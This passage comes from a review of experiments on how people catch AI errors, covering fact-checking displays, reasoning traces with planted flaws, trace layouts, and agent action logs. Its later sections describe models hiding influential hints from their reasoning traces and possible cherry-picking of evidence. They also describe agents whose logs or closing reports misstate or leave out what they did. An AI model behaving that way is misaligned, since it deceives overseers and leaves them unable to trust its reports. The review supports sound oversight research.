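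People who saw the passages and people who saw ChatGPT's rationale were about equally accurate overall, at 73% and 74%, compared with 59% for people who saw neither. Those with the rationale were also much faster, taking one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they judged only 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people with the passages. People who saw both judged 43% correctly, although they took as long as those with only the passages and evidently read much of the text.

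Si and colleagues also showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. This raised people's accuracy to 56% when ChatGPT's usual verdict was wrong but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. Many people chose the side that sounded more convincing, and ChatGPT could write convincing arguments for false claims. People did about as well with the passages alone.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links to sources instead of passages. Their 308 participants answered obscure factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Everyone saw an answer from a fictional language model, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with a rationale and three links.

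The formulas from signal detection theory can put the results of the three experiments on one scale. An error here is a wrong verdict or answer from the AI, and a person detects it by giving the opposite answer. The calculations pool everyone in a group and use the 45% estimate for the full display in the first experiment.

| Experiment and display | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
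|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jain and colleagues** | | | | |
| No assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Evidence, rationale and verdict | 86% | 45% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| **Si and colleagues** | | | | |
| No help | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Rationale with verdict | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Passages and rationale with verdict | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
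| **Kim and colleagues** | | | | |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Answer and rationale | 78.2% | 17.2% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer, sources and rationale | 79.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

In all three experiments, evidence or sources made people better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. When people already had the evidence, adding a rationale did little or nothing to improve this ability but made them more likely to agree with the AI. The harm from rationales therefore seems to come mostly from a shift in people's criterion for agreeing.

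The differences in sensitivity are uncertain, especially for Si and colleagues, who had 16 people per group. The values for Kim and colleagues are negative because they chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly. Without sources, participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, because the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

A rationale can also expose a mistake. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one rationale for the answer "skin" included figures that contradicted it, putting skin at 64% water and lungs at 83%. When the rationale for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people answered correctly 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong rationales contained a contradiction, so those three questions may have been easier. In the earlier experiment, 41% of the people who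 overruled a wrong rationale from ChatGPT gave a contradiction as their reason.

### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence helps people check an answer only if they look at it. Kim and colleagues found that participants clicked at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases that included links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked any. When the model was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who did not, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they usually stayed with the wrong answer.

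Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdict and confidence score for each of eight claims, along with two documents that opened inside the page. Nearly two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim. The study is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis.

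Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group saw only the verdict and score, another also saw a rationale for the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. The groups used wrong verdicts 36%, 39% and 32% of the time, respectively, with no reliable difference between them. Sensitivity was close to 1 in all three.

This suggests that a rationale does less harm when people can see the evidence, though the passages and rationale in the earlier experiment seemed to work less well together. The difference may be because this study's explanations pointed to particular parts of the documents, so people could compare the two, and because the option to do more research let people reject a verdict without deciding it was wrong. All the groups saw a verdict and could open the evidence, so we can't tell from this study how people would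 have done with the evidence alone.

The explanations also led people to read less. In the group without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. In early trials, by contrast, Warren and colleagues had asked people to judge whether a claim was true, and people read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. They wanted participants to evaluate the AI, so they changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim. An overseer who only needs to know whether a claim is true may do well to read the evidence and ignore the AI.

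More detailed evidence can make people warier without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI's answer into claims, matches them to claims in scientific papers, and marks unsupported statements and relevant findings the answer leaves out. They asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with this interface and the other with ordinary links to passages in the papers.

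| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell reliably, but participants edited just as much. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a cluttered new interface in about 20 minutes left them little energy to rewrite. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question.

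The measure of reliance does not reliably show how many errors people caught. It counts changed words, so someone who corrected the one false number in a draft would appear to have relied on the AI far more than someone who rewrote every sentence but kept the false number. The study shows that people did not edit more, but they may have edited better or worse.

### The case for hiding the verdict

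Jain and colleagues recommend showing search results and quotations without the AI's conclusions when the AI is unsure. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) also found that a language model's wrong labels misled people judging whether statements were true.

But the ten displays do not isolate the effect of the verdict, because none showed the evidence and verdict without the rationale. A verdict on its own did no reliable harm, and neither did evidence with a rationale but no verdict. The clearest harm came from showing all three. Designers do not yet know whether hiding the verdict would be enough to prevent this harm, or whether they would have to hide the rationale too.

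The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. Let r be the share of verdicts that are right, and suppose that people respond to right and wrong verdicts as they did in the experiment. Expected accuracy is then:

with search results and evidence: 79.3r + 64.0(1 − r)

with evidence, rationale and verdict: 86r + 45(1 − r)

for the assistant alone: 100r

At r = 0.605, these give 73.3%, 69.8% and 60.5%, as in the experiment. Evidence gives the highest accuracy until r reaches about 0.74. Above about 0.76, the assistant alone is more accurate than a person with either display. The fuller display is best only between those two values, so there is rarely a good reason to use it if the goal is overall accuracy.

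The real crossing points are probably different, because people also find the assistant's confident sentences easier. But Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern. At higher confidence, some fuller displays worked better than evidence, but the assistant alone was usually better still. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. An overseer who must catch dangerous errors may need to check confident verdicts too, and would have more reason to avoid a display that halves the odds of correcting a wrong one.

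Hiding the verdict does not remove the AI's influence, because the AI still chooses the evidence. The quotations that people saw came from a run that had ended in the assistant's final verdict, so they may well have leaned towards it. The assistant's selection may even be what helped, since people who saw only the unselected search results did little better than people with no assistant. (The difference between those two displays was not reliable, however.)

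The evidence in these experiments was mostly reliable. Kim and colleagues' sources tended to be accurate even when the answer was wrong, and Si and colleagues used a separate search program to retrieve passages from Wikipedia. An AI could instead support a false sentence by quoting real pages and leaving out the one that contradicts it. Warren and colleagues warn that such cherry-picking could be highly persuasive. Their participants could not see who had written the documents, and some took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

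Quotations also suit some tasks much better than others. Each item in the main experiment was a single sentence, and people could often tell whether it was true by finding the right web page. But a long report can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true, and people can't look up whether a newly written program has a bug. For such tasks, an assistant would need to provide something else that a person can check, such as a test that makes the program fail.

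## Reasoning traces in different forms and layouts

With a reasoning trace, overseers can search a model's working for mistakes even when they cannot look up the answer, as with a new physics problem. When researchers compared answers with and without a trace, the trace helped people recognise right answers but not wrong ones. Later experiments tested which flaws readers notice in a trace and whether a different layout helps.

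### Five displays for answers people could not check

In the entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, each participant judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were right. One group saw only the answer. A second also read the full trace, and a third read another model's summary of it, which was under 250 words. The fourth group read arguments for the answer, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. A further model wrote these arguments from the question and answer alone.

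| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

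The last two columns are calculated from the first two percentage columns, and the paper's own tables differ by about a percentage point on some of these figures.

People who read the trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but they accepted just as many wrong ones, so the error detection rate was 46% either way. It seemed to rise substantially, to 53%, only when people saw arguments on both sides.

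In their introduction, Palod and colleagues write that traces significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. By their own measure, the answer-only group had the most false trust of all. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Because half the answers in the experiment were wrong, it can be calculated from the share of wrong answers accepted (W) and the share of right answers accepted (R):

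false trust = W ÷ (W + R)

with the trace: 54.0 ÷ (54.0 + 75.0) = 41.9%

with the answer only: 54.2 ÷ (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3%

W is almost the same in both groups and R is larger with the trace, so false trust is lower. The claim that traces persuade people comes from a different number, the share of all answers that people accepted, which rose from 57.3% to 64.5% with the trace. The whole increase was in right answers, so it doesn't show that people became more credulous. Palod and colleagues suggest that the answer-only group did badly because it had nothing to judge the answers by. That is plausible, but it implies that the trace gave people something useful.

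They also conclude that only the arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the trace helped equally by d′, which measures this ability separately from people's general willingness to accept answers. People who read the trace were more willing to accept answers, so they caught fewer errors.

None of these differences is well established, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for them. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point gap in the share they accepted, like the one between the trace and the two-sided arguments, could easily be due to chance. The rise from 60% to 75% in right answers accepted is less likely to be due to chance.

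The trace seemed to help people who did not already know the answer. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. Those who thought they might solve it given more time gained slightly more from the trace, judging 61.7% correctly with it and 47.4% without it. People who said they knew the answer at once did worse with the trace, judging 63.6% correctly with it and 80.0% without it. This last comparison rests on few responses, since participants seldom knew the answer. If the difference is real, reading a trace can lead people to abandon something they know.

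After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They called the full trace helpful 56.5% of the time, less often than any other display. The one-sided arguments scored highest, at 83.0%, although the model that wrote them was not involved in producing the answer.

The published figures also imply that people caught far fewer errors when they found a trace helpful. They rejected only about 16% of the wrong answers behind traces they called helpful, compared with about 78% behind traces they called unhelpful. A trace that reads smoothly may make people less careful, and a muddled one may make them suspicious. That suspicion would have some justification, since more than half the answers behind unhelpful traces were wrong. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because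 they had already rejected its answer.

### Flaws planted in moral reasoning

Someone who reads a trace and accepts a wrong answer may have overlooked a mistake, or the trace may have contained no mistake they could recognise. To measure how often people overlook mistakes, researchers need traces with known flaws. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) made such traces for *Critical or Compliant?* and showed them to 800 people on Mechanical Turk.

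Each person saw one picture with a short description, a step-by-step moral argument about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers took traces that both human annotators and an AI checker had found free of flaws, then altered one step. For example, if a picture showed a woman taking a colleague's sandwich from an office fridge, an omission might remove the step noting that she had not asked. A contradiction might be a later claim that the sandwich was hers. A hallucination, or invented detail, might be a label reading "help yourself".

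Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They could correctly report an error even when the trace led to the right verdict. The researchers counted a verdict as right if it matched the scenario's label in the dataset they used.

| Trace | Flagged, verdict right | Flagged, verdict wrong | Flagged overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
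| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 66.3% |

People missed about a third of the contradictions and invented details, and three-fifths of the omissions, even though the question told them to look for errors. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they can spot a missing step only by working out what the argument needs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some omissions may not have struck people as errors, since people leave out obvious steps in ordinary conversation.

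When the verdict was wrong, people flagged more traces of every kind, including those with no planted flaw. Their detection rates rose because they used a lower criterion for reporting a flaw, not because they read more closely. Calculated from the table, sensitivity was lower with a wrong verdict than with a right one, falling from 1.88 to 1.53 for contradictions and from 1.25 to 0.56 for omissions. The criterion fell by 0.8 to 1.0. Many readers apparently took a conclusion they disliked as evidence that something was wrong with the argument. These values are uncertain because the 4% in the table's first row represents only about four people.

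Those readers were being reasonable, because an argument with a clearly wrong conclusion probably does have a flaw somewhere, whatever the annotators decided. But this shortcut works only for people who can already judge the conclusion, so it doesn't help an overseer who needs the trace because they can't judge the answer themselves.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the traces, adding words such as "perhaps" and "might" to some and "definitely" and "it is evident that" to others. People flagged 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust hardly changed, so asking about these alone would not have revealed the effect. The percentages seem to include traces without planted flaws, because they average about 46%, while people flagged 58% of the flawed traces on average. Some of the drop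 may therefore come from fewer false alarms. The researchers report that the confident tone made the most difference for omissions, which people were already worst at finding.

The same researchers had six AI models look for the planted flaws, using the question they had put to people. Omissions were again the hardest, with detection rates between 30% and 68%. In a separate test with an AI judge, the instructions mattered a great deal:

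| Instructions to the AI judge | Omissions found | Contradictions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 20% |
| The same task, with each kind of flaw defined | 79% | 98% | 20% |
| Check especially for missing premises | 90% | 82% | 50% |

Giving the judge definitions more than doubled its detection of omissions without increasing false alarms. The figures may overstate the judge's performance, because an AI checker had already used the same definitions to screen the traces. Still, it would be easy to give human readers a short list of flaws to look for, which Park and colleagues did not try. The last row shows the danger of naming only one flaw, which led the judge to report missing premises far too often.

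### The same steps as text, code or a graph

People may also miss mistakes because a trace is one long block of text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented the same step-by-step solutions to school arithmetic problems in four layouts. The first was plain text. The second divided the text into steps that the reader clicked through. The third turned the steps into lines of simplified computer code, and the fourth drew them as a graph, with boxes for quantities and arrows for operations.

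The researchers randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one layout each. Every student judged whether each of ten solutions, four to seven steps long, was correct and picked out the wrong step in any they judged incorrect. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
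| Text in clickable steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive layouts reliably beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences among the three were not reliable, and neither were the differences in time.

Zhou and colleagues call the first column an error detection rate in their abstract, but it also counts the one correct solution. A student who rejected all ten solutions without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. The correct solution adds at most one point in ten, which puts bounds on the true detection rate. For plain text, the rate is between 71% ((7.35 − 1) ÷ 9), if every student recognised the correct solution, and 82% (7.35 ÷ 9), if none did. The same calculation for the graph gives 84% to 95%. The ranges do not overlap, so students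 with the graph caught more errors than students with plain text. The experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution.

Much of the benefit may come from features other than the graph. All the interactive layouts also showed the problem beside the solution, listed the key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour throughout, while plain text had none of these aids. Adding them and the buttons to the text accounts for 7 of the 12 points between plain text and the graph. A coloured list of quantities would probably provide much of the improvement, though nobody has tested it alone.

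The statistics also contain a mistake. The paper reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = .004, for the overall comparisons of accuracy, of locating the wrong step and of time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce identical values. The pairwise comparisons of layouts have their own test values and may well be sound, but the finding needs to be replicated.

### Plans, subproblems and templates

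Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about structure. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems using six prompting methods and showed the results as ordinary text. In the plan format, for example, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. In the subproblem format, it broke the question into smaller ones and answered them in order.

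Fifty students each looked for errors in all six solutions to one problem in arithmetic, logic or general knowledge. Some of the solutions contained a planted error.

| Format | Students who found it most helpful overall | Error traced to the right step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 of 50 | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Subproblems | 11 of 50 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
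| Majority vote among five solutions | 0 of 50 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
| Direct answer | 3 of 50 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Plan, then solution | 13 of 50 | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Solution from a general template | 7 of 50 | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The third column counts only cases where a student named a particular step. The false alarms include students who answered that they could not tell, so false alarms look slightly more common than they were.

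In every format, students noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the flawed solutions. They were much better at locating the error in plain text than in plans, and by a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But six formats make fifteen pairs to compare, so one gap that large is less surprising. Plain text was also not clearly better than subproblems.

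Lim and colleagues also stress that the formats students preferred produced more false alarms, but the counts are too small to support this. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as two false alarms in 26 against five in 26 about four times in ten.

The high rate of noticing probably owes something to the design. Students saw six solutions to one problem, and only some of them were flawed, so a solution that disagreed with the others stood out. An overseer reading a single trace has no such comparison. (One who had several independent solutions would, and that might help more than any layout.)

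### Why structure helped in one experiment and not the other

Zhou and colleagues found plain text the worst of four layouts, while Lim and colleagues found it the best of six formats for locating errors. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because neither team tested the other's alternatives, which included graphs in Zhou's study and plans in Lim's.

The prompting method seems the most likely reason for the difference. Zhou and colleagues fixed the steps first and then presented them in several ways, so students given the graph checked the same calculation as students given the text. Lim and colleagues had the model write a new solution for every format, so their formats differ in length, wording and detail as well as structure, as they acknowledge. They also had to plant an error separately in each version. None of the 12 students who found the faulty step in a plan named the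 type of error correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text, which suggests that the errors in the plans may have been more obscure.

A plan also means that the same mistake can appear in two places. If the plan is to subtract a discount twice and the solution does so, a reader might reasonably blame either step, but the researchers counted only one as correct. This would lower the score for locating errors without making anyone worse at noticing them, which is the pattern Lim and colleagues found.

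Interactivity could contribute too, but the evidence is weak. The code layout didn't hide the later steps and did about as well as the clickable text, so revealing one step at a time probably doesn't explain the benefit. Nobody has compared a clickable graph with a static version of it.

The samples are too small to rule out any of these explanations. Zhou and colleagues had about 31 students per layout, and most rows in the table from Lim and colleagues rest on fewer than 30 flawed solutions. The experiments also differed in difficulty. With plain text, students in the first experiment identified the wrong step 66% of the time. In the second, students did so for 21 of 24 flawed solutions, or 88%, which left little room for another format to do better.

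The safer lesson for designers is to improve how the screen presents the model's steps without changing the steps themselves. Asking the model for a more structured argument changes what there is to check, and how much students liked plans was a poor guide to how well they could find mistakes in them.

### Traces of a hundred steps

The solutions in both experiments were only a few steps long, but traces from current reasoning models often have more than a hundred steps, including false starts, repetitions and corrections. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users about how they read such traces, then interviewed 16 people who had tried a tool for finding errors in them.

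The nine users read some parts of the traces more carefully than others. One started by asking whether the plan was reasonable. Another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for places where the model repeated itself, taking repetition as a sign of difficulty. The users complained that traces were too long and lacked a summary. Four could not connect conclusions to their premises when the model had gone back to revise something. To check a claim, users searched the web or relied on what they knew.

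The tool, ReasonDiag, splits a trace into sentences and checks facts against web searches. It tests logical steps with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. ReasonDiag then marks suspicious steps in red on two diagrams. In one interview, a mathematics student used it on a subtraction problem with 97 steps. She followed a red line back from the final answer to a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

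Another participant examined a trace about baseball statistics. Early in the trace, the model added "but I'm not sure" to a player's figures. It later repeated the same figures as fact, although it had found no new evidence. A reader who skipped to the conclusion would have seen only the confident version, and in the experiment by Park and colleagues, confident wording led people to flag fewer flaws.

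The 16 participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. Chen and colleagues did not count how many errors people caught with it or compare its users with people reading plain text, so the rating shows only that participants liked it. The diagrams also became hard to read as traces grew. When many steps depended on one another, a participant said, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". The graph that helped students with a seven-step sum may be of little use for a hundred steps unless software groups the steps first.

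Automatic flags also give people false alarms to check. On 13 traces that people had labelled by hand, ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty. At those rates, a trace with 15 faulty steps would have about 39 flags, of which 27 would be false alarms. A simpler method, asking GPT-5 about each sentence, found 66% of the faulty steps, and 43% of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, reasoning that checking a flagged step is quicker than searching the whole trace. This reasoning holds as long as people keep checking the flags.

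Even a real mistake in a long trace may be harmless, because the model may correct it later. In the subtraction problem, the model reached impossible digits several times, then went back and fixed some of them. An overseer who rejects an answer because of an early mistake may therefore be rejecting a correct answer.

Most people read only a summary of the trace, though the apps of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text in March 2026, according to Chen and colleagues. Summaries are shorter, but they leave out steps by design. A reader who notices a gap cannot tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary just doesn't include it. People already find omissions less often than any other kind of flaw.

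### Influences that a trace does not mention

All of these displays depend on the trace containing the reason for a wrong answer, but it may not, because a trace need not reflect the computation behind the answer. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached right answers after traces that made no sense, and others in which the trace's correctness was only loosely related to the answer's.

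Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether models mention something that might have swayed them. Each multiple-choice question included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. Mehta told eleven models to think step by step, and only 20.7% of their 1,908 responses mentioned the hint. When Mehta then asked whether there had been any hints, 99.4% of the replies confirmed that there had been.

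Mehta's evidence does not fully support the conclusion that models see hints and choose not to report them. The 20.7% covers every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so had no need to mention it. The follow-up question also mentioned hints explicitly while the original question was still in the conversation. A "yes" therefore shows that the model could find the hint when asked, but not that the hint had affected its answer or that the model had withheld anything.

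The findings still matter to an overseer because models often followed the hints. In the tests of hints about what a user believed, models gave the suggested wrong answer 45.5% of the time and mentioned the hint 43.6% of the time. If a trace left out the hint, an overseer would see an ordinary argument for the suggested answer.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no reliable difference to how often they reported hints (21.8%, p = .38). Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but in a control test without any hints, Mehta still counted 68.2% of responses as reporting one. Part of that figure may be an artefact, because Mehta's software searched responses for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted a reply like "I notice no hints". The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points, which word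 matching cannot explain.

For an overseer who has only the trace to go on, the chance of catching a wrong answer is roughly

share caught = v × n

where v is the share of wrong answers whose trace contains a visible flaw, and n is the share of those flaws that the reader notices. Suppose v is 70%. A reader who notices 66% of visible flaws, as students with plain text did, would catch 46% of the wrong answers. One who notices 85%, as students with the graph did, would catch 60%. No layout could take either reader past 70%, because the other traces contain nothing to find. To catch those errors, the overseer has to test the answer itself, for instance by putting the solution of an equation back into the equation.

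## Action logs of AI agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through other software, such as by clicking through websites or editing files. Its overseer may have to judge what it did along the way as well as what it produced. The software around the model records each click or command as it happens, so this part of an action log, unlike a reasoning trace, does not depend on the model's own account. But few people read the full log, and the shorter versions they read instead can omit the step that went wrong.

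### Plans, steps, screenshots and reports

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research. Its log consists of an editable plan, step descriptions, summaries, screenshots and a final answer. A coding agent's log is similar, but has commands and file changes instead of clicks and screenshots. The model writes the plan, the summaries and the closing report in both logs.

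A log grows with the number of actions, even when the result stays short. One task for Magentic-UI was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The answer is a single amount, but the agent has to look up several prices, and each page it opens adds to the log. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The agents took about 2 million actions, or roughly 110 per session. At ten seconds per action, reading an average log would take 18 minutes. In 48% of the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent also passed some of the work to another agent, whose actions the overseer would have to check too.

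### A web agent and three redesigned logs

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies in February 2026, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once, as someone might when leaving an agent to work in the background. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten to list a website's tuna appetizers and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

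Many of the mistakes were small decisions inside a long log. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two of the twelve participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

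Participants found the log long and repetitive. Some saw a warning sign and carried on, including one who noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. The study had no comparison group that saw a shorter log or no log, so it cannot show that the log's length caused the misses.

For the second study, the researchers made three summaries of the log by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text about the answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the summaries to judge finished answers and could still open the full log. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

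| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 427 seconds |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 542 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that an agent visited sensible pages in a sensible order without showing that it misread one of them. But each summary was tested on different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Even if the tasks were equally hard, chance would produce a gap as large as 9 versus 15 about one time in ten.

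### What twelve people can show

The third study tested a new interface built around the list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking an item took the user to the matching step and screenshot in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the existing log and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Existing log | Redesign | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
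|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The value of −0.65 means that people who caught an error did so about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster, on average, with the redesign. If the times follow a bell curve, about 74% of catches with the redesign were faster than the average catch with the existing log. If confidence also follows a bell curve, the value of 0.85 means that people were more confident in about 80% of their misses with the redesign than in the average miss with the existing log. The value of 0.18 for accuracy is below the usual threshold for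 a small effect.

The published averages also show that people caught 13 of 24 errors with either display. Accuracy rose only because false alarms fell from two to none.

The intervals give the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Those for accuracy and time include zero, so the redesign might have made no difference to either, or made them worse. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and the researchers calculated several such effects, so one could easily look reliable by chance. The true difference in the error detection rate could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction, by a rough calculation. Twelve people are enough to show that experienced users miss errors with both displays and to learn what reasons they give, but too few to show that a redesign leaves accuracy unchanged.

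The researchers put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met according to its own log, even if the log was wrong. They suspect the ticks reassured people, much as a wrong verdict misled people in the fact-checking experiments, which would explain a rise in false confidence. Participants could also use the browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

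### Silent defects in working code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) followed people while they checked a coding agent's work. The researchers asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

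Participants could not hand in code that failed the checks, so they had to deal with the visible failures. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Nearly everyone did some checking. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each defect they failed to fix:

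| What the person did | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures came from checks that were too general. People who produced a revealing result understood it in 30 of 35 cases. The main difficulty was working out what to test, and a longer log of the agent's actions would not necessarily help with that.

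After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the defect. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

Smart glasses recorded where people looked, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing. Neither reliably indicated when someone would miss a defect. People who fixed a defect moved their eyes less on average, but this did not hold among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Typing records were more informative, showing that people went without typing for 62% of the time on defects they fixed and 43% on those they missed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also spent longer on defects they fixed (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 for those they missed),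 though some of that time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect needs a larger test.

### What closing reports leave out

Many developers first read the message an agent writes when it finishes. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these reports with the recorded actions in 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, measured by how many actions of each type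 it listed.

The reports covered only 9% of actions mostly because they were short. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. A sentence about changing twelve files would count as one action. Many of the actions left out were probably routine, such as reading a file.

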